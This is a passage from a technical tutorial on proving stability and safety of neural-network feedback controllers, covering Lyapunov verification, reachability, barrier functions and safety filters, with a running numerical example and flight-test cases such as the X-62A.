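Straight lines still fit poorly over a large box, so branch and bound divides each inconclusive box in two and computes a new bound for each half. On a smaller box the lines lie closer to the true function, and more neurons keep a single sign. The program can cut the longest side, but cutting the side along which the linear bound varies most usually works better. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

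In Li and colleagues' standard procedure, the verifier first follows gradients from many starting points to look for a counterexample, which is a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, it computes bounds over the whole box once before splitting the box into pieces. The verifier proves the condition if every piece passes, and refutes it if it finds a counterexample. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown", and the controller may or may not be stable.

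Engineers can repeat the check with different values of ρ to find the largest one that passes. In the running example, the check passes for ρ = 4.4 outside a small interval around zero, because even at x = 4.4 the worst change is −0.02. With ρ = 4.6, the verifier can find the counterexample x = 4.55 and w = 0.1, for which the next state is 4.56. Bisection would approach 4.5, the limit found earlier.

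The loop may still be stable if a condition is refuted, because the candidate V may be the wrong one or ρ may be too large.

The states around zero need separate treatment, because V stops decreasing there. Li and colleagues give a version of the condition for plants with disturbances, in which w becomes an extra side of the box:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

If ψ(w) never exceeds ν and ν/κ ≤ ρ, then V stays at or below ρ whenever it starts there. In the running example, we can take ψ(w) = |w|, so ν = 0.1. The largest κ that works in the clipped range is 1/ρ − 0.2, so the condition 0.1/κ ≤ ρ again gives ρ ≤ 4.5.

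### Other kinds of solver

Before bound propagation, researchers mostly handed the Lyapunov condition to general-purpose solvers.

| Solver | How it reaches a proof | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver | Searches for values that violate the condition and shows that there are none | Struggles when the plant, controller and V are all complicated |
| Mixed-integer program | Gives each ReLU a yes-or-no variable and maximises the violation | Needs plant dynamics made of linear pieces |
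| Sum of squares | Writes an expression as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative | Needs polynomials or a similar special structure |
| Bound propagation with splitting | Bounds the condition on each box and divides the inconclusive boxes | The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables |

According to Yang and colleagues, satisfiability solvers had produced only simple controllers. Mixed-integer programs worked for larger systems, but only after an engineer replaced the real dynamics with a piecewise linear approximation.

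The exact method in *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses a V made of flat pieces. It lists every region of the state space on which the network is linear, more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and tests the Lyapunov condition in each one. The tests apply to the true smooth dynamics instead of an approximation. The method has proved stability for systems that leading verifiers currently cannot handle. The paper also proves that checking such a V is co-NP-complete. One state that violates the condition is enough to refute it, but every known algorithm for confirming that the condition holds takes exponential time in the worst case.

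### Training for the verifier

Whether a proof succeeds depends heavily on how the engineer trained the networks. In counterexample-guided training, a program searches for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, adds them to the training data, retrains the networks and searches again. Early versions ran a slow exact solver in every round. Yang and colleagues showed that a quick gradient search is enough during training, with one rigorous check at the end. They used this method to produce the first proofs for neural controllers with output feedback, where the controller receives only some measurements and a second network estimates the state.

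Even after training removes the counterexamples and V decreases at every state, the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove this without an enormous number of splits. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on the bounds themselves. Linear bound propagation consists of differentiable operations, so the training program can adjust the networks' parameters to push the worst-case bound on each box below zero. The program starts with a coarse grid of boxes and splits those on which it cannot yet prove the condition. An extra term in the objective rewards a large region of attraction. Without this term, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere.

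The hardest test was a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane.

| System | Training | Verification time | Volume of proven region |
|---|---|---|---|
| State feedback, 6 dimensions | Counterexamples (Yang and colleagues) | 1.1 hours | 3.29 |
| State feedback, 6 dimensions | Certified bounds (Shi and colleagues) | 49 seconds | 54.39 |
| Output feedback, 8 dimensions | Counterexamples (Yang and colleagues) | 8.9 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
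| Output feedback, 8 dimensions | Certified bounds (Shi and colleagues) | 0.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With output feedback, the new proven region has 164 times the volume of the earlier one. This gain is smaller than it sounds, because an eight-dimensional region needs to be only 1.9 times as wide in every direction to have 164 times the volume. The new region still fills only about 0.1% of the box that the verifier searched.

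The time of 0.8 hours also depends on work done during training, which had already divided the box into about 20 million pieces and proved 94% of them. The verifier started from those pieces. When it started from the undivided box, it had not finished after 12 hours. Even from the divided box, it examined 2.7 billion boxes, whereas the proof for an inverted pendulum with a strong motor needed only 12 boxes.

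### How large a system can be

The largest system in Shi and colleagues' experiments has eight dimensions, four of which describe the error in the state estimate. They name low dimension as a limitation of their own work and of earlier work on the problem. Halving every side of a box produces two pieces in one dimension, 256 in eight and 4,096 in twelve. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also uses branch and bound on graphics processors, and reduces the splitting by bounding the networks' second and third derivatives. It handles six systems under disturbances, but concludes that verification can still become intractable as the dimension rises.

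Verifiers have handled larger systems when the claim covers only a few seconds. A yearly competition on neural-network control systems tests tools that compute, step by step in time, a set containing every state the loop can reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The largest system with a proof is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose altitude must reach a target band and stay there within a five-second horizon. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of the six variables that could vary. None of these results proves stability, because the quadrotor could still drift away after the five seconds.

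The tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases as in 2025, although some had become faster. A spacecraft-docking problem with only four state variables remained unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear speed limit. A cart-pole was difficult for most tools because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and the computed set can grow a little too large at each step. None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

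The competition also provides evidence that training a controller for verification makes it faster to verify. It includes two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained on individual states and the other on sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

### Stability by construction

Engineers can avoid a new search for every network by fixing a structure in which all possible parameters give a stable loop. In the running example, let the network choose a gain θ instead of the command. The controller applies u = −θx, clipped at 1 as before, and the network's last layer can produce only values of θ between 0.7 and 1.7. Without clipping, the loop is

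x[k+1] = (1.2 − θ)x[k] + w[k]

The factor 1.2 − θ always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, even if θ changes at every step. The state therefore shrinks at least as fast as under the original controller, and the ultimate bound is still 0.2. Clipping does not weaken either result while |x| is below 1.43. Above that, every permitted θ produces the full command, so recovery is still certain for |x| up to 4.5. The proof covers every network with this last layer, including a badly trained one.

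However, the structure excludes some acceptable controllers. For instance, a controller that saves energy by applying no input until |x| reaches 1 would keep a state that starts near zero within 1.3, but no θ between 0.7 and 1.7 reproduces it.

*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* tests its method on a much larger system, a network of 45 intersections in the Chinese city of Qinzhou. The learned policy sets only the weights in a blend of stable rules. In the experiments, one rule used queue lengths from road detectors and the other used travel times from connected vehicles. The learned blend cut average delay by 15.6% compared with the first rule and 8.6% compared with the second. The gain over the best fixed blend was about 7%, which is a fairer measure of what learning added. When the policy was used on another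 network without retraining, delays were only 2.4% higher than with a policy trained there.

The state of such a traffic network includes a vehicle count for every movement at every intersection, which is far too many variables to divide into boxes. The proof doesn't need boxes because it uses properties that all the blended rules share. However, few plants already have a known family of stable rules.

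### What the proof takes for granted

A verifier checks the equations that an engineer gives it. Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known, and some benchmarks simplify them further. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a stability benchmark in which a small ReLU network approximates a quadrotor's physics. A proof on this benchmark applies to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the error of this approximation, which is a question of robustness.

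The model also includes how often the controller updates its command. In the ARCH competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can model only a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption it found that the same network does not meet the specification.

Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. The theorems concern real numbers, but computers round them, so a verifier may compute a bound just below zero when the exact value is just above it. Interval methods can prevent this by rounding every bound outwards, but this makes the computation somewhat slower and the bounds somewhat looser.

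Rounding also affects counterexamples. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and the judges could count both as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must meet its constraints exactly. If the network's output misses its constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still be classified differently depending on how the software executes the network.

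A tolerance can also weaken the theorem. Li and colleagues' introductory example checks that V(x⁺) is less than 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶, since V cannot strictly decrease at the equilibrium. Taken literally, this proves a very small ultimate bound instead of convergence, because V is only guaranteed to fall to about 10⁻⁵, where the 10% decrease equals the tolerance.

The controller's own processor also rounds, often more coarsely than the computer that ran the proof. Suppose the controller in the running example stores its command in eight bits, which gives 256 levels between −1 and 1. Rounding changes the command by up to 0.004. At x = 0.5 the proof has a margin of 0.15, so V still decreases, but at x = 0.205 the margin is only 0.0025, and V can rise. If we add the rounding error to the disturbance, the ultimate bound increases from 0.2 to about 0.208.

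## Safety as constraint satisfaction over time

A proof that the state converges leaves open what happens on the way. Safety concerns every step of the trajectory. A closed loop is safe if

g(x[k], u[k]) ≤ 0 for all k ≥ 0, from every starting state in X₀ and for every disturbance sequence with values in W

In the running example, g(x, u) = |x| − 6. The definition permits no violations, so it is stricter than a limit on their probability or average number. It covers only the harms written into g.

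A system can satisfy its constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Suppose the state of the running example is 4.8, which is 1.2 below the limit of 6. The controller applies its strongest command, −1, at every step, and the disturbance stays at its worst value, 0.1. The next state is 1.2 × 4.8 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.86. After that come 4.93, 5.02, 5.12, 5.25, 5.40, 5.57 and 5.79, and at step 9 the state reaches 6.05 and breaks the constraint. No controller could have prevented the violation under this disturbance, because no stronger command was available.

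### Invariant sets

Engineers therefore look for an invariant set, a set S of states such that any trajectory that starts in S stays in S. The definition has three versions, which differ in whether the controller is fixed and whether there are disturbances.

| Notion | Condition for every state x in S | Largest such set within the constraint, running example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward invariance | With the controller π fixed and no disturbance, the next state is in S | −5 to 5 |
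| Control invariance | Some permitted command u puts the next state in S, with no disturbance | −5 to 5 |
| Robust control invariance | Some permitted command u puts the next state in S for every w in W | −4.5 to 4.5 |

Each condition applies to one step but covers all future time, because the next state is also in S and the same argument holds for it. An invariant set that lies inside the constraints is a safe set.

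In the robust version, the controller must choose u before w arrives. If it could measure w first, it could cancel each disturbance with u = −w and hold the state at zero, so the set {0} would be invariant. Since it cannot, the smallest robust control invariant interval around zero is |x| ≤ 0.1.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) reserves the term "safe set" for the largest robust control invariant set inside the constraints. A largest one exists because the union of two such sets is also robust control invariant. From any state in the union, the controller can use a command that keeps the system in whichever set contains that state.

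In the running example, the largest safe set is |x| ≤ 4.5, the limit found earlier for recovery under the worst disturbance. Thisּ set is a quarter smaller than the constraint allows. The trained controller already applies the full command near the edge of this set, so it keeps the whole set invariant. If the constraint were |x| ≤ 3, every state that satisfied it would be safe, because the strongest command can always bring the state back from 3.

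The safe set depends on the assumed disturbances. Fisac and colleagues note that a large bound on w shrinks the set and restricts the controller, while a bound that is too small can invalidate the guarantee. If a steady disturbance of 0.15 acts on the running example, a state that starts at 4.5 violates the constraint at step 11. In Fisac and colleagues' experiment, a small quadrotor learned to fly a vertical path close to the ground, and the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not account for. The quadrotor could then hit the ground even under a robust safety policy. It avoided the ground when the software compared the model with measurements during the flight and kept away from regions where they disagreed.

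They also prove that, in continuous time, it is enough for the bound to hold along the edge of one suitable invariant set, because a trajectory has to cross that edge to leave the set.

### Working backwards from the violations

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts with the states that violate a constraint and works backwards in time to find every state from which the worst disturbance can force a violation. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a discrete-time version:

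V(x, K) = ℓ(x)

V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w), k+1) }

Here K is the last step of the horizon, and ℓ(x) is the margin to the constraint, which is negative when x violates it. In the running example, ℓ(x) = 6 − |x|. The value V(x, k) is the smallest margin from step k to step K when the controller makes the best choices and the disturbance is as bad as possible. The inner "max min" is a game in which the controller moves first. The outer minimum includes the margin at the current state, so a later recovery cannot cancel a violation.

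The state 4.8 has the value 1.2 with no steps left. With one step left, its value is the smaller of 1.2 and 6 − 4.86, which is 1.14. The value falls to 0.21 with eight steps left and to −0.05 with nine, so the ninth pass correctly marks 4.8 as unsafe.

The candidate safe set starts as |x| ≤ 6, and each pass removes the states from which no command can guarantee that the next state stays in the current set. The bound on |x| falls to 5.75, 5.54 and 5.37 in the first three passes and is 4.54 after 20. It approaches 4.5 but never reaches it, so a calculation over a finite horizon can include states that are safe only for that horizon.

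In continuous time, f gives the rate of change of the state, and the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

The first term keeps the value from exceeding the present margin. In the second, ∇V is the vector of slopes of V with respect to each state variable, and the whole term is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory when both sides play optimally. At every state and time, neither term is negative and at least one is zero.

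Standard solvers compute V on a grid. The result is close to the largest safe set, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 81 points per variable has about 530,000 points with three variables, 280 billion with six and 6 × 10²⁴ with thirteen.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function replaces the backward calculation with a condition that engineers can check at one state at a time. They choose a function b and claim that the set S where b(x) ≥ 0 is safe. S must lie inside the constraints, and for every x in S there must be a permitted command u for which

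b(f(x, u, w)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)) for every w in W

Schoellig and colleagues give this condition for a plant without disturbances. The function α is of class K, and α(r) never exceeds r. It limits how much b can decrease in one step. With α(r) = 0.1r, for example, b can decrease by at most 10% per step. If x is in S, the next value of b is at least b(x) − α(b(x)), which is not negative because α(r) never exceeds r, so the next state is also in S.

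For the running example, take b(x) = 4.5 − |x| and α(r) = 0.1r. When |x| is above 1.43, the trained controller applies the full command, and b grows by 20% per step even in the worst case. At x = 0, b can fall by 0.1, from 4.5 to 4.4, and the condition allows a fall of up to 0.45. The condition holds throughout S, which proves that |x| ≤ 4.5 is safe. With b(x) = 6 − |x| instead, the condition fails at x = 6, where b is zero and may not fall, but the strongest command leaves the state at 6.3.

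A barrier function may rise or fall inside S as long as it never becomes negative, whereas a Lyapunov function must decrease wherever the state is away from the equilibrium.

Engineers often work in continuous time with a plant of the form ẋ = F(x) + G(x)u. The condition is then that some permitted u satisfies

∇b(x) · (F(x) + G(x)u) + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

On the edge of S, where b is zero, this means b must not decrease. In discrete time, checking the edge is not enough, because a state can jump over it. In the running example, the command +1 can move the state directly from 4.4 to 6.38.

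Finding b is the difficult part. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a barrier function takes less computation to obtain than a reachability solution, but it generally covers only part of the largest safe set and is hard to construct for nonlinear plants. In the running example, b(x) = 3 − |x| gives a valid proof but does not show that the states between 3 and 4.5 are also safe. Engineers who have a reachability value function can use it in the same way as a barrier function, for instance to correct unsafe commands.

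### Learned barrier functions

A neural network can represent many more shapes than a formula chosen by hand, so researchers train networks as barrier functions and then try to verify them. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends the bounding method that others use for Lyapunov functions. The continuous-time condition includes the network's slopes, so the verifier computes linear bounds on both the slopes and the network's output. It divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and if the bounds on a simplex are inconclusive, it splits that simplex at its longest edge.

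The verifier proved the condition on 100% of the state space in all six benchmarks. States outside the claimed safe set pass automatically, so this does not mean that every state is safe. The easiest case took 1.7 seconds and 1,432 regions, and the hardest took 36 minutes and about three million regions. On the same networks, an older satisfiability solver took about 11 and 30 minutes for two cases that the new method finished in under six seconds each, and it timed out on two others. The largest network had layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons.

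### Learned reachability

Networks can also replace the grid in a reachability calculation. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, samples random states and times, evaluates the left-hand side of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition and adjusts the network to bring the result towards zero. In practice, a residual error remains at most points, so the learned value may be too low, which makes the controller exclude some safe states, or too high, which can cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe.

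Ordinary training penalises overestimates and underestimates of the true value equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the network to stay below the true value. The learned value is the margin ℓ(x) minus a quantity that is positive while time remains, so it cannot exceed the present margin. The training objective pushes the residual past zero in the safe direction by ε. An extra term prevents the network from satisfying this one-sided objective by classifying every state as unsafe, as it did when trained without the term.

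For each network, the table gives the share of sampled points at which it violated the condition for a conservative value and the share of unsafe states that it classified as safe. Only the first two systems have a known exact solution.

| System | State variables | Condition broken, DeepReach | Condition broken, ConDR | Unsafe states classified as safe, DeepReach | Unsafe states classified as safe, ConDR |
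|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 25% | 1% | 0.22% | 0.09% |
| Two aircraft, absolute position | 6 | 52% | 3% | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 49% | 3% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 49% | 3% | Unknown | Unknown |

These errors are much smaller, but they do not guarantee safety. Givens and colleagues prove that if the residual exceeds its limit by at most δ at every state and time, then all states with a value above δT are safe over the horizon T. Their 200,000 samples support such a bound on only 99% of the domain, with 99.9% confidence, and the remaining 1% could contain larger errors.

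Crashes can also be frequent when classification errors are small. In the six-variable aircraft problem, simulations started only from states that are safe according to the exact solution, and the opponent followed a learned worst-case strategy. The aircraft collided in 16% of runs without correction, in 9.8% when DeepReach's value function was used to correct the commands, and in 7.8% when ConDR's was used. One possible reason is that the correction is computed from the slopes of V, which can be wrong even where the sign of V is right.

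Feng and colleagues avoid the slopes during training by using the discrete-time recursion. They train a network for each short window of time, starting with the last, and freeze it before training the network for the preceding window. In their hardest safety test, a 13-variable quadrotor had to fly through a gate within strict speed limits. The learned safe set covered 3.73% of the state space, and a subset covering 3.65% passed verification. Coverage is low mainly because gravity makes a violation unavoidable from most random starting states. No part of either competing method's safe set passed. One of these methods, which used reinforcement learning, classified about 68% of the states as safe even though its controller failed in every test run.

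"Verified" here means statistically that, with very high confidence, at most 1% of states in the verified subset lead to a violation. Vertovec and colleagues prove a stronger claim, which covers every state. On 40-variable and 80-variable systems with known solutions, about 2% of the states that should have failed still passed as successful.

Summary scores can hide the errors that matter most. In the running example, a learned set from −4.4 to 4.6 would have the right length and overlap almost entirely with the true set, yet it would contain states from which a violation can be unavoidable. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports, from tests on a vertical drone and a 40-variable system, that comparing volumes can miss errors at the boundary. It also reports that networks trained on the residual are sensitive to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training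 update.

Some methods therefore use learning only to produce a candidate. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure that first shrinks the candidate region to make formal verification easier, then refines it using counterexamples.

### Safe sets from data

All these calculations need the dynamics f, or at least a simulator. If engineers have only measurements, they can look for a set that is invariant under every model that fits the data. Suppose we know the running example has the form x[k+1] = ax[k] + u[k] + w[k], but not the value of a. We apply no command at x = 2 and observe a next state of 2.45. Since w is at most 0.1 in size, a must lie between 1.175 and 1.275. The worst case is 1.275, for which the largest safe set is |x| ≤ 3.27. This set is more than a quarter smaller than the one we could use if we knew a, and further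 measurements could recover some of the difference.

Kiani and Lagoa (2025), in *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems*, generalise this idea to nonlinear plants with many unknown coefficients. The models that fit the noisy data form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Kiani and Lagoa prove that if their condition holds at every corner, the set is invariant for every model in the polytope. *Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) assumes less about the form of the dynamics. It uses pairs of successive states and a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far apart the next states can be when the present states are close together.

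For most methods that treat the plant as a black box, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids this growth for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable in the next state. Traffic networks are a common example, since adding cars now does not reduce the number of cars later.

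The running example with its trained controller is also monotone. If a simulator shows that x = 4.5 and w = 0.1 lead to 4.5, then every lower state and every lower disturbance lead to at most 4.5, so one query is enough to check the upper limit. For larger systems, Alavi and colleagues train a barrier function that is itself monotone, divide the state space into cells and check only selected extreme points. Under mild assumptions about the cells, the number of queries grows linearly with the dimension. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

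These systems are far larger than those in the reachability experiments, and the certificates are formal proofs. However, the method applies directly only if every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. The engineer must also know from the physics that the system is monotone, because a finite number of queries cannot establish it.

### Why neither stability nor safety implies the other

The weak controller u = −0.21x shows that a stable loop can be unsafe. Without the actuator limit, its loop is input-to-state stable, but a steady disturbance of 0.1 pushes the state from zero past 6 at step 92. An undisturbed loop can also break a constraint while converging. The earlier two-variable example would do so if each variable had a limit of 6.

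For the opposite case, suppose the controller applies no command while |x| is below 1 and otherwise behaves like the trained controller. From any state with |x| below 1, the next state has magnitude at most 1.3, so the set |x| ≤ 4.5 is still invariant and the loop is safe. But its equilibrium at zero is unstable. Without disturbances, a state that starts at 0.01 grows by 20% per step until it passes 1 at step 26. The controller then halves the state, which starts growing again and never settles.

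This loop stays bounded, as any safe loop must if the constraints limit every state variable both above and below. If the only constraint were x ≤ 6, a controller could let the state go to minus infinity and still be safe.

Software for designing controllers treats stability and safety as separate problems. *TRUST* (Gardner, Wooding and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes one recorded trajectory of an unknown linear or polynomial plant and searches for either a Lyapunov function for stability or a barrier function for safety. The user must specify the starting region and the unsafe regions for a safety problem, but not for a stability problem.

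One function V can sometimes prove both stability and safety. If V cannot rise above a level ρ after starting at or below it, the set where V ≤ ρ is invariant. If that set also lies inside the constraints, it is a safe set. In the running example, V(x) = |x| with ρ = 4.5 meets both conditions under the constraint |x| ≤ 6. If the constraint were |x| ≤ 3, the stability proof would still hold, but the engineer would have to lower ρ to 3 to prove safety.

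## Safety filters and backup controllers

Even when nobody has proved that a controller is safe, engineers can use a safe set to guarantee safety by placing a safety filter between the controller and the actuator. At each step, the filter checks whether the proposed command could take the state out of the safe set. If it could, the filter changes the command as little as possible to keep the state inside. The controller can be a large neural network, a human pilot or a program that is still learning, because the proof concerns only the filter, the safe set and the model of the plant.

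### One step of a filter

Given a proposed command u_p, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² over all permitted commands u, subject to f(x, u, w) being in S for every w in W

Here S is a robust control invariant set inside the constraints, so the problem has a solution at every state in S, and the next state is also in S. If u_p already meets the condition, the closest safe command is u_p itself, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

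In the running example, S is |x| ≤ 4.5. Suppose the state is 4 and the learned controller proposes +1. The next state could be 1.2 × 4 + 1 + 0.1 = 5.9, which is inside the constraint of 6 but outside S. From 5.9, the worst disturbance takes the state to 6.18 even if the actuator pushes back at full strength. Staying in S requires 4.8 + u + 0.1 ≤ 4.5, so u can be at most −0.4. The filter therefore sends −0.4, and the next state lies between 4.3 and 4.5.

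When |x| is at most 2.83, no permitted command can take the state past 4.5, so the filter passes every command unchanged. It also never alters the commands of the trained controller from the earlier sections, because that controller keeps S invariant by itself.

### How the designs differ

A barrier-function filter replaces the condition "the next state is in S" with the barrier condition b(f(x, u, w)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)). With b(x) = 4.5 − |x| and α(r) = r, the two conditions are equivalent, so the filter again sends −0.4. With the stricter choice α(r) = 0.1r, it sends −0.85. Schoellig and colleagues note that in continuous time, if the command enters the dynamics linearly, the filter's optimization problem becomes a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. In discrete time, the problem can be nonconvex and harder to solve.

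A reachability filter uses the value function from a backward calculation. In Fisac and colleagues' version, the controller may do anything inside the safe set, and the filter imposes the computed safe command only at the edge. The filter needs little computation at run time because the value function is computed beforehand. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) trains a network to represent the value function, using trajectories that barely satisfy the constraints, and applies the resulting filter to human-driven cars at the limits of their grip.

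A predictive filter avoids computing a large safe set. At each step it looks for a plan of T commands that satisfies every constraint and ends in a small invariant set S_f, where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Among all such plans, it picks one whose first command is closest to u_p, applies that command and plans again at the next step. Suppose S_f is |x| ≤ 1 in the running example and each plan allows for the worst disturbance. The filter then covers starting states up to 3.09 with T = 5, 3.93 with T = 10 and 4.41 with T = 20. At x = 4, it finds no plan with T = 10, but with T = 20 it sends the command −0.51.

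Shielding, which began in reinforcement learning, simulates a fixed backup controller instead of searching for a plan. The shield predicts the state that the proposed command would produce and starts the simulation from that state. If the simulated trajectory stays safe, the shield applies the proposed command. Otherwise, it applies the backup controller's command. At x = 4, the backup controller would send −1, which changes the command more than safety requires.

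The Simplex architecture also keeps a simple, trusted controller in reserve, but a monitor determines when that controller takes over the whole task. A monitor that uses only the current state has to switch early. In the running example, it must switch at 2.83, because above that a single bad command could take the state out of S. The proof then depends on the monitor and the trusted controller, both of which can be much simpler than the network.

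| Design | Computed beforehand | Computed at each step | If no safe command exists | Sent at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | The barrier function b | A small optimisation over one command | Relax the condition as little as possible | −0.4 |
| Reachability filter | The value function for all states | A lookup of the value and the safe command | Apply the command with the best worst-case margin | −1 |
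| Predictive filter | A small terminal set and its controller | An optimisation over T commands | Continue the last valid plan, or relax the constraints | −0.51 |
| Shield | A backup controller and a set where it is safe | A simulation of the backup controller | Keep running the backup controller | −1 |
| Simplex | A trusted controller and a switching boundary | A check of the boundary | Keep the trusted controller in charge | −1 |

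A safe command always exists inside a correctly computed safe set. The table's fourth column matters when the model was wrong or an unexpectedly large disturbance has pushed the state out of the set. At x = 4.6 in the running example, the filter would need u = −1.12, which the actuator cannot deliver. Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which adds a slack variable ε ≥ 0 that measures the violation and a penalty λ₁ε + λ₂ε² to the objective. With a heavy penalty, the filter sends −1, leaving a slack of 0.12. If the disturbance is zero, the state falls to 4.52 and then to 4.42, back inside S. No design in the table can prevent the state from eventually breaking the constraint if the disturbance stays at its worst value.

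### Ground-collision avoidance on military jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter aircraft from flying into the ground when a pilot faints or becomes disoriented. It works much like a shield, with the pilot as the unproven controller. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the software predicts a collision by combining the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map. At the last instant it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, though the pilot can override it.

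The US Air Force has used an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s and says Israel will install it on its F-16s. The US Navy will also fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Controlled flight into terrain causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

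The saves are strong evidence that a backup manoeuvre can work in service. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The saves also do not show how well a filter would work with a neural network, whose mistakes may be quite different from those of an unconscious pilot.

### AI-flown aircraft

The US Air Force has flown machine-learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. This is close to a Simplex design, except that the final backup is a person. In the late 1990s, engineers showed that the system worked, and it was left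 unchanged when the AI software was installed in 2022. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots", but the school rated every test flight as low risk.

DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems in the first flights, although the aircraft behaved differently from the simulations in some respects. The programme later flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

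These flights show that a team can test frequently changing, unverified software on a real jet if an independent layer can take control away from it. They provide less evidence of how well the automatic layer would perform alone, because a safety pilot was always aboard. However, Fisac and colleagues warn that handing control to a pilot often leads to accidents.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned formation flight with a neural controller. To separate the filter's performance from the network's, some of the planned tests replace the network with a scripted controller that lets engineers deliberately trigger the collision-avoidance and geofence functions.

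### A barrier-function filter in flight

A smoother kind of filter flew on the same aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 test points over five flights, in which a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. They believe these flights were the first use of a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

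Their filter, Guardrails, relies on a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. From the current state, the software simulates this turn over a horizon T and computes a safety value:

h_I(x) = the smaller of (the lowest margin to any limit during the turn) and (the margin by which the aircraft ends in the backup safe set)

If h_I is not negative, the turn is a safe way out. The filter then mixes the pilot's command u_p with the backup command u_b:

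u = (1 − λ)u_p + λu_b, with λ = exp(−β max{0, h_I})

Far from the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control, while at the edge of the safe set λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control. The parameter β sets how sharply control passes between them. In the running example, mixing +1 and −1 with λ = 0.7 also gives −0.4. The method doesn't solve an optimisation problem or need the slopes of h_I, which would take a lot of computation for an aircraft.

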